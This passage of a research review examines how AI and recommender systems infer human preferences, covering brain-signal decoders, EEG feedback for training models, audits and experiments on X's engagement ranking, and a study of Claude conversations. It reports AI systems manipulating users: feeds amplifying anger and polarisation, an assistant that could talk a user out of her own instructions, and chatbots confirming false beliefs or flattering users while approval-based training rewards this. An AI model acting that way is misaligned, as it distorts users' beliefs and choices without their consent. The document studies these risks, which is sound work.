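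These constraints handle the earlier examples better than the eight objectives do. The altered Bob would endorse what happened to him, but the ban on spreading factual errors protects him. Derek has no false beliefs about poetry, but he would later regret the plan, so it is ruled out. The trainer could nudge Diana, provided the change in her stays within the limits on influence, because she would be glad of it afterwards and would be told nothing false. The constraints can separate her case from Bob's because they depend on whether a belief is true, which the reward numbers don't reflect.

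That protection covers only matters of fact. A feed could gradually give someone a taste for short, exciting videos without teaching them anything false, and they might be content at the end. Only the limits on influence could then prevent the change, and whether they did would depend on the cap, the budget and the baseline, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system, and accept that "no system at all" is the wrong one for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

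So somebody has to decide which development is good. Kanwal and Tran concede that alignment is "underdetermined without further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements". They think their framework is valuable because it makes such commitments explicit. The objection partly applies to every design, since leaving Diana on the sofa is also a decision about how she will develop, and a feed has to show something.

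This objection applies more strongly to some of the constraints than to others. An outsider can check whether a chatbot is spreading false claims about vaccines without having a view about how its users should live, but needs such a view to choose a baseline for someone with an addiction. A manufacturer that could classify a taste for Doritos as an addiction could justify almost any diet. If the same company sold the pantry, set the influence budget and profited from the snacks, the constraints would offer the owner little protection.

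One alternative is to let people decide how an assistant should treat their future preferences, as Alice did when she told it to refuse her later requests. Carroll and colleagues say that their model doesn't explicitly represent such preferences and suggest adding them. But Alice may later withdraw the instruction. If the assistant always accepts the withdrawal, it can gain by talking her into it, and if it never does, she can't change her mind. It could accept the withdrawal only when its own influence hadn't caused it, but to tell whether that was so, it would need to know what Alice would have wanted without an assistant.

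## Laboratory studies: reading preferences from brain signals

Brain recordings provide evidence about preferences that does not depend directly on what people do or say. Neuroscientists can use value signals in these recordings to predict purchases somewhat better than guessing. So far, though, asking a particular person what they want has worked much better. Brain data have been more useful for forecasting what large groups of strangers will choose.

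### What the instruments measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which increases in parts of the brain where neurons have recently been active. The blood responds slowly, so the signal lags behind their activity by about 4 to 6 seconds. For *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned the whole brain every two seconds in cubes 2.9 millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The main advantage of fMRI is that it can record from deep inside the brain, but the person has to lie still in a large, expensive machine.

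Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, often a thousand times a second and with almost no delay. But the skull blurs these voltages, so researchers can tell only roughly where in the brain they come from, and a blink or a clenched jaw can obscure them.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures changes in blood flow from the light that comes back. The equipment fits in a headband and tolerates some movement, but it reaches only the outer layer of the brain. The signal is also slow. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) allows for a delay of 5 to 7 seconds.

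### How researchers train and test a decoder

A decoder is a statistical model that turns recorded brain activity into a prediction, such as whether someone will say yes to an offer. Genevsky and colleagues' 30 participants lay in a scanner and considered 36 documentary films that were seeking money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Each participant had $5, and one of their decisions, picked at random, would count for real. The researchers summarised the brain activity before each decision in a few numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the change in signal in a particular region. They then looked for the weights b that best matched the participants' answers in the formula

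P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)])

This is the two-option logit formula, with a weighted sum of brain signals in place of the difference in value.

They fitted the weights on a random 80 percent of the decisions and scored the decoder on the other 20 percent. A high score on the decisions used for fitting would mean little, because a scan contains tens of thousands of cubes and the experiment had only about 1,080 decisions. With so many cubes, some combination would fit any list of answers, even a random one.

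The researchers also used equal numbers of yes and no decisions, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Participants said yes to about 40 percent of the films, so a decoder that always predicted "no" would have scored about 60 percent without this step.

Testing a decoder on new decisions by the same people can still overstate its accuracy. If a generous participant's scans happen to look unusual, the decoder could learn to recognise that person's scans and always predict "yes" for them, without learning how brains respond to films people like. A stricter test leaves one person out of the training data, predicts that person's choices, and repeats this for everyone. It is also closer to how a commercial headset would work if customers didn't have to answer hundreds of questions first. When Genevsky and colleagues tested a whole-brain decoder this way, it was right 58.7 percent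 of the time.

### Value signals

The best-established value signals are in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pooled 206 fMRI studies and found that activity in both regions increased with subjective value, both when people made decisions and when they received rewards, and for money as well as rewards like food. Other regions, including the anterior insula, responded to both very good and very bad options, which suggests that they track how important or arousing something is.

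Pooling studies shows that an effect is common, but it can also hide differences between the studies. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing different tasks may distort the list of regions that seem to represent value. They therefore analysed only studies using one kind of auction, in which a person states the most they would pay and then buys at a randomly drawn price only if it is no higher than that amount. This gives people an incentive to state their true maximum.

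Value signals don't appear in the same brain region in every experiment. *Human risk taking and metabolic state* reports two studies that used the same kind of analysis. The first found a value signal in the ventral striatum, but the second found value signals only in other regions.

Inferring value from brain activity is riskier still, because a region can be active for several reasons. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined results from 466 fMRI experiments. They found that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex belongs both to the network that tracks value and to the default mode network, which is more active when people have no task to do. Strong activity there while someone looks at a bag of Doritos might mean that they want it, or that their mind has wandered.

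### Predicting purchases

For *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people as they shopped. Participants saw a product, then its price, and then chose whether to buy it, with four seconds for each step. They bought about 30 percent of the products. Activity in the nucleus accumbens while they looked at the product predicted that they would buy it. Once they saw the price, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted a purchase, while activity in the right insula predicted that they would not buy the product.

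From these three signals, the researchers could predict purchases with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. After the scan, participants also reported how much they liked each product and what they would have paid for it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure of fit was 0.105 for the brain signals, 0.528 for the reports, and 0.533 for both together, so adding brain data gave a statistically reliable but tiny improvement.

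The comparison may slightly favour self-reports over brain data, since people who have just bought something may say they like it more to seem consistent. But participants also saw the products twice. The second time, they bought 87 percent of the products they had bought before and declined 95 percent of those they had declined. With equal numbers of purchases and refusals, predicting that people would repeat their first choice would be about 91 percent accurate.

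Other signals may reflect a good price more than a desire for the product. Schaefer, Buratto and colleagues (2016), in *The Feedback-Related Negativity and the P300 Brain Potential Are Sensitive to Price*, found that an EEG response to a price offer predicted whether people would buy. The response was sensitive to prices lower than people had expected, so someone could show it for a cheap toaster without particularly wanting a toaster.

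The people in these studies knew they were about to choose. In 2014 Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested whether brain responses recorded while people were not choosing could also predict their choices. They scanned people who were only looking at pictures of snacks, and afterwards had them choose between the snacks. A model fitted to some of the responses and choices predicted choices between new items and by new groups of people well enough to show that the method was feasible. Anita Tusche and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2010 for cars that appeared in the background while people concentrated on another task. Offering people a choice is easier for goods like snacks, but such methods could be useful where nobody can observe a choice, for example about a public good that no one buys individually.

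### Forecasting markets from small groups

A company can predict what will sell without knowing what any one person wants. Genevsky and colleagues' participants judged the Kickstarter films before anyone knew which would reach their funding targets. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 films had reached them. The researchers repeated the experiment with 32 other people and another 36 films, of which 14 reached their targets.

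| What the model predicted | Accuracy from behaviour or ratings | Accuracy from selected brain regions | Accuracy from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own choices | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Kickstarter results | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Kickstarter results, second experiment | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

Adding brain data to participants' ratings did not improve predictions of their own choices. But activity in the nucleus accumbens helped forecast results on Kickstarter, which the participants' choices and ratings did not forecast significantly better than chance. In the first experiment, a model using data from the whole brain reached 67 percent accuracy.

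The samples are small because each film counts as one observation. An accuracy of 67 percent means 24 of 36 films were predicted correctly, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 61.1 percent of the time. The researchers compared their model with a chance level of 50 percent, which makes the model look better if the test films were similarly unbalanced.

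Simpler clues, such as the type of picture, might also have predicted funding. In the first experiment, 83 percent of the films advertised with a picture of a face reached their funding targets, compared with 50 percent of those with text and 17 percent of those with a place. There were 12 films of each kind, so predicting success for the faces and failure for the places, and guessing at random for the text, would have been right about 72 percent of the time. However, nobody knew this pattern in advance, and accumbens activity still helped to forecast funding after the researchers controlled for the type of picture.

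Why would a few people's brains forecast a market better than their choices? Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, suggest that the value of an option to a person has two parts:

value to the person = part shared with other people + part specific to the person

In their account, early activity in the nucleus accumbens mostly reflects the shared part. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the final choice depend more on the specific part, which is noise when forecasting what strangers will do. Consistent with this, they found that participants' responses to the same items were more alike in the accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

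Researchers tested whether brain activity in a small group could help predict the choices of a larger one. They used scans of 32 people judging crowdfunding projects and 33 people watching online videos, along with the choices of 2,956 and 992 people, respectively, recruited on the internet. For the crowdfunding projects, the scanned people's brain activity accounted for 25 percent of the differences in popularity with the internet sample, their choices accounted for 10 percent, and the two together accounted for 31 percent. For the videos, brain activity accounted for 22 percent, choices for 0.5 percent, and the two together for 23 percent.

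The scanned people's choices were more useful when the internet users resembled them. Among the quarter of the crowdfunding sample closest to them in age, education and similar respects, the scanned people's choices accounted for 19 percent of the differences and their brain activity for 21 percent. Both figures come from models fitted to one set of items and would probably be lower for new items. The internet samples were also a poor stand-in for real markets, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the original results for the crowdfunding projects and 0.24 for the videos.

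If this account is right, accumbens activity is a poor way to learn what the smart pantry's owner wants. It predicts markets well partly because it leaves out much of what distinguishes one person's preferences from another's.

Asking people about their feelings instead of their choices may provide some of the same information as brain signals. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of 28 people who considered appeals for small loans. Their accumbens activity and their ratings of how positively excited they felt both predicted which appeals would succeed online better than their lending choices did. In the crowdfunding experiments, such ratings did not help with prediction.

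Genevsky and colleagues add that knowing which part of a choice generalises could suggest "levers for intervention". For example, loan appeals with a smiling face can increase accumbens activity and attract more lenders. A method for forecasting people's choices can therefore also help change them.

### Wanting and liking

A signal that predicts choices need not predict enjoyment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward, often triggered by the sight or smell of something associated with it, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, but experiments on animals have changed one without changing the other.

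Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers can estimate liking from their faces. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed most of the neurons that supply a rat's forebrain with dopamine, a chemical messenger. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but their facial reactions to sugar remained normal. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat eagerly by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, but the rats showed no more signs of liking the food than before.

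Robinson and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so people can crave a drug more while enjoying it less. Berridge also distinguishes both processes from wanting in the ordinary sense, which involves a goal a person can state, such as giving up cigarettes. A smoker may feel a strong pull towards a cigarette, expect little pleasure from it, and sincerely want to quit.

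The accumbens activity that predicts purchases probably has more to do with wanting, in Berridge's sense, than with liking or considered preference. It appears before people receive anything, and Genevsky and colleagues interpret it as positive feeling in anticipation. The match is inexact because fMRI measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and one part of the accumbens in rats also amplifies liking. If the pantry's owner looked at a bag of Doritos during a scan, their accumbens would probably respond strongly. This would confirm that they find Doritos tempting, which they already know, but it wouldn't show that they want the pantry to order more.

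### Brain signals as feedback for AI

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback have to pay people to compare thousands of outputs. Several research groups hope to replace some of that work with signals recorded while people watch or read.

The oldest approach uses error-related potentials, brief EEG responses when someone notices a mistake. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had people watch a robot choose between two targets, and the robot switched to the other target when a decoder detected this response. Santaniello and colleagues cite studies in which adding these signals to reinforcement learning made training more efficient. Knowing that one target is wrong identifies the right one if there are only two, but leaves nine possibilities if there are ten. The observer also has to know which target is right, so the signal reflects a mismatch with what they expected, which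 could occur even if the robot had found something better.

EEG can detect an intention slightly before someone acts on it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues (2011) found that EEG and muscle signals from 18 people in a driving simulator could predict an emergency stop about 130 milliseconds before they pressed the brake. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.6 metres in that time. The drivers braked moments later, so researchers could check these predictions, but no comparable event shows whether a decoder has identified a considered preference.

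Santaniello and colleagues propose a system called NEURO-LOOP, which would use fNIRS to train an AI agent while a person watches it. Their 25 participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When participants watched, the agent performed well until software made it start to fail. The researchers then used decoders to classify the agent's performance from participants' brain activity, either as good or bad or into one of three grades.

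The researchers scored the decoders by F1, which combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of relevant moments that are found. The decoders averaged 0.67 with two grades and 0.46 with three, but only when the same people supplied the training and test data. The other scores below are averages across the study's six conditions.

| How the researchers tested the decoder | F1, two grades | F1, three grades |
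|---|---|---|
| On people in the training data | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| On new people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| On new people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing on new people. A short calibration helped, but it requires examples with known answers, so some labelling is still needed. The delay of 5 to 7 seconds would also cause difficulty in a working system, because a Flappy Bird player makes several moves in that time and the system would have to work out which of them the person was reacting to. NEURO-LOOP has not yet trained an agent.

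The decoders also learned about the agent's performance rather than the participants' preferences, because the researchers' software set the labels. When participants were watching, the software labelled the agent's actions as bad from the moment it made the agent start to fail until the end of that attempt. If a participant had been hoping for a crash, the software would still have labelled their reaction to a safe landing as a response to good performance.

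Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG to train a language model. They took existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews and trained a decoder to pick the more positive sentence in each pair. Guessing would be right half the time. A decoder using only the text was right 79.3 percent of the time, and one using both text and EEG, 82.9 percent. Replacing the EEG with random noise reduced accuracy to 75.4 percent, so the recordings contained useful information, but most of the accuracy came from the text.

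The researchers then used the decoder's judgements to train a language model to write positive reviews, and it did about as well as one trained on human ratings. When given the opening of a real review that asked whether anyone needed a 77-minute film on its subject, the trained model wrote "Absolutely!" and praised the film. The readers had been trying to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative. The researchers treated positive sentences as preferred without asking the readers what they preferred, so a reader who loves harsh reviews would still have counted as preferring praise.

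In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring people's own opinions. Ten participants looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers from EEG recorded before the button press, with 80.7 percent accuracy (chance was 50 percent). The researchers asked for each rating twice and discarded trials where the two disagreed, which removed cases where people were unsure. They report that the decoder's performance on new people is still limited without calibration.

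They then connected the decoder to image generators. If the EEG suggested that a person was dissatisfied, another AI model compared the image with the request, rewrote the prompt and tried again, up to five times. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 percent.

Even an imperfect decoder can help select good images. If 65 of 100 images are good and the decoder correctly classifies 80 percent of both the good and the bad images, it will accept 52 good images and 7 bad ones, so 88 percent of those it accepts will be good. But the AI model that rewrites the prompts might have produced much of the improvement by itself. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their system with one that made the same number of revisions without EEG. Many of their requests specified details, such as seven ice cubes and three coins, that a model could check without EEG.

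The most convincing proposed use of the method is for people who cannot speak or press a button. But all ten participants in the EEG recordings were healthy, so the study does not show how well the method would work for people with severe paralysis.

### The circularity problem

A decoder learns from labelled examples, and the labels come from choices, ratings or a researcher's idea of a good outcome. If the labels systematically misrepresent what people want, the decoder will learn the same errors. Even a perfect decoder trained on the office worker's choices would predict the five bags of Doritos they eat, although on reflection they would choose one.

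The same problem affects the search for value signals. *Neural Representation of Valenced and Generic Probability and Uncertainty* describes a standard method of finding them, which is to look for regions where activity rises with participants' own ratings. If people consistently overrated tempting food, this method would pick out regions whose activity matched the inflated ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour and does not strictly apply to brain recordings, but training a decoder on choices reintroduces the ambiguity of behaviour.

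Recordings made apart from choice, like those of Smith and colleagues, can help to separate some errors from preferences. If someone takes crisps because they are at eye level, a brain response recorded earlier, away from the shelf, cannot reflect that influence. The training choices might contain the same bias, but researchers can deal with this by randomising the positions of the items. Occasional slips also matter little, because someone who prefers apples but presses the wrong button one time in ten will still choose apples more often over many trials.

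The method works less well when the error is part of the valuation. If someone gives in to crisps every evening and regrets it every morning, crisps will consistently appear as the better option in the training choices. The decoder will then classify the response to temptation as a sign of preference, even if that response is later recorded when no choice is on offer.

An experiment by Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) suggests that value signals in the brain may not reflect considered preferences. They scanned dieters who had rated foods for taste and for health. Among those who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health. Among those who usually gave in, it reflected only taste, matching what they chose and not the diet they said they were on. Both groups were making choices in the scanner, so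 responses recorded without a choice might have been different.

The market studies show that brain activity can contain information missing from a person's own choices. But the researchers tested their forecasts against what other people chose, so the studies provide no evidence about whether anyone would have been happier with the options their brain activity indicated.

A better test would train a decoder on choices people had made with full information and time to think, then apply it to their hasty ones. Where the decoder's prediction differed from the hasty choice, researchers could check whether the person later regretted that choice. Shah and colleagues similarly used tasks with known goals to learn how simulated people err. The method would work only if a given pattern of brain activity meant the same thing in both situations, and hunger or craving could easily change that. Researchers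 would also have to collect the considered choices first, and the pantry's manufacturer could use those directly, or apply them to similar households, without scanning anyone.

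## Observation: what feeds and assistants that learn from behaviour do to their users

Social media companies infer their users' preferences from what they click, reply to and watch. Outside researchers have checked the results by using browser extensions to record what a feed shows people and asking the same people what they want to see. Most of this evidence comes from X, formerly Twitter. X's ranking keeps people on the platform longer than a simple list of recent posts does, but it also favours political posts that they are less likely to say they want.

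### How a feed turns behaviour into a score

In the documentation for its published code, X describes how it fills its "For You" feed. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere on the platform. A neural network then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gives the post its score:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

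PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists 15 reactions that the model predicts, including clicking on a post, sharing it and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. Viewing time can also be predicted, weighted and added to the sum. Twitter's 2023 algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

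The weights greatly affect a post's score. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, two invented posts would score as follows.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
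|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 2% | 2% | 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.56 |

The insult ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The weights have since changed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on a later version of the code, reports that a reply has ten times the weight of a like. It explains that rare actions get larger weights partly because their probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score.

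Publishing a feed's formula reveals only part of how the feed behaves. According to an analysis from the Knight First Amendment Institute, two different algorithms trained on the same behavioural data will usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

Many platforms also ask some users whether a post interested them, and use predictions of the answers to help rank posts. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, and engagement still influences the ranking most.

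### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

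The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to a rival political group | +0.24 |
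| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they rated the political tweets it chose slightly lower than those in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm would get a better rating than one from the chronological feed about 45 percent of the time. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so for political content their stated preferences differed from those revealed by their behaviour.

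The comparison with a chronological feed helps to rule out the explanation that people simply follow angry accounts, but only partly, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

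In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built each person a new feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed had less hostility towards the person's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

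A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. The effect may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, which may have included few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between tweets that a person wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, the feed showed much less hostile content and no more from the person's own side.

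### Whose values X amplifies

Epstein and colleagues compared X's ranking with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users and measured how they prioritised 19 values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed. They then calculated which values X "amplified", meaning that expressing them made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

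The rank correlation between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed was 0.302, on a scale from 1, when two lists are in the same order, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between people's own values and the values the algorithm amplified was −0.150. The algorithm was therefore somewhat more likely to amplify posts at odds with a person's values, although this correlation is weak and leaves many exceptions.

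The ranking tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. This suited Republicans better than Democrats.

| What the researchers compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same comparison in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
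| Values associated with the posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values associated with the posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values associated with the posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The last three rows suggest an explanation. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. If the algorithm weights replies heavily, a Democrat who argues with conservative posts will see more of them and so have more to argue with.

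Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs experimental testing. Their evidence on replies is also thin. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 people and report that 6.8 percent were replies, which would be about 65 replies if the percentage refers to the same data. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article about the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts do not support so broad a claim.

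### Experiments on what ranking does to attitudes

Both audits measured what the algorithm selected and, at most, how people felt immediately after reading it, so neither shows that a feed changes people. To show that, researchers have to alter some people's feeds at random and compare those people with others. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) did this with 1,256 volunteers on X in the summer before the American presidential election.

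The study's browser extension intercepted each feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as polarising. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

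Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended the experiment 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The researchers equate these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The shifts are small on a scale of 100 and the intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments found opposite effects of similar size, which strengthens the evidence.

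Anger and sadness also fell or rose by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but these effects had faded by the final survey. The researchers did not follow the changes in warmth for longer. A commentator quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the causal mechanism convincing but warned against generalising the size of the effect from such a tense period.

When asked afterwards, 74 percent of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. People cannot easily resist or endorse an influence they have not noticed. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, but ordinary users do not consent each time a company adjusts its ranking.

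Removing the polarising posts had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X or reacted to posts. However, people reposted 0.46 percent of posts with the altered feed and 0.74 percent without it, and the experiment was too small to distinguish that gap from chance. A company that removed such posts might therefore still lose engagement.

Large studies on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that switching people to a chronological feed had no significant effect on their political attitudes. However, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the "For You" feed made opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative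 political positions* (2026) reports that the experiment ran for seven weeks in 2023 and that turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

One possible reason for this asymmetry is that people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on, and those accounts stay in their chronological feed after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off could then miss much of its influence. The same possibility complicates the Twitter audit.

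All these experiments measured political attitudes, which are related to preferences but not the same. They show that ranking can change the people whose behaviour it learns from, which studies of simulated recommenders could only suggest, but not that X's algorithm changes people to make them easier to satisfy.

### Feeds ranked by the user's own values

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, users could tell a feed what they value directly. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that lets users do this with Schwartz's 19 values. A language model labels the values in each post, and the system ranks posts by combining those labels with weights for how much of each value the user wants to see.

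In an experiment with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about their values. In another with 250 people, participants set the weights themselves while watching their feed change. Each person then saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one ranked by values and one by engagement, and had to identify which was which.

People could tell the two apart, though this became harder as they combined more values, until adding more made little further difference. The task is a modest test of whether the system tracks preferences. If people could not recognise their own settings in the feed, the controls would give them little real influence over it.

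The two rankings were almost unrelated. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists are ordered, was 0.06. At that average, a post that ranked above another in the engagement feed also ranked above it in the value-ranked feed about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the posts were shuffled at random.

A person could correctly identify the feed full of posts about humility and still prefer the other one. Epstein also warned, in the Stanford article, that ranking by stated values could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. The article mentions algorithms that look for values shared across political divides as an alternative, but someone would have to decide that people should see more of what they have in common.

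### Assistants that people ask to decide

A chatbot can influence a person's choices more directly than a feed, by telling them what to think or writing what they will say. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025.

The researchers define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a conversation, the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation had features that could lead to disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot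 against them. It has severe potential to distort actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic gives the approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
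|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those about software.

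These rates depend on the judgement of a model made by the same company as the chatbot. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Users typically asked for what they got, so the conversations do not fit the usual picture of manipulation. They asked, for example, whether they were in the wrong or what they should write to a partner. In one group of conversations, the chatbot wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. By the counterfactual test, such an assistant tracks preferences well, at least the ones people express in their requests. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else need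 not be harmful, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice.

They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs, and found apparent distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message will not return to the chatbot to say so.

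The researchers applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

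This gives some real-world support to the worry, raised by the experiments on simulated users, that training on approval can reward harmful influence. It is not proof, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such answers were.

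In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might be due to new versions of Claude, to users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, or to a change in who left ratings.

Observing conversations cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to an ex-partner might otherwise have asked a friend, or sent something worse. Sharma and colleagues cite randomised trials that address part of this question. In two of them, sustained use of AI for personal conversation or advice did not discernibly improve well-being in the long term. In another study, talking to a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict.

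### Whether a stated value is more truly one's own than a click

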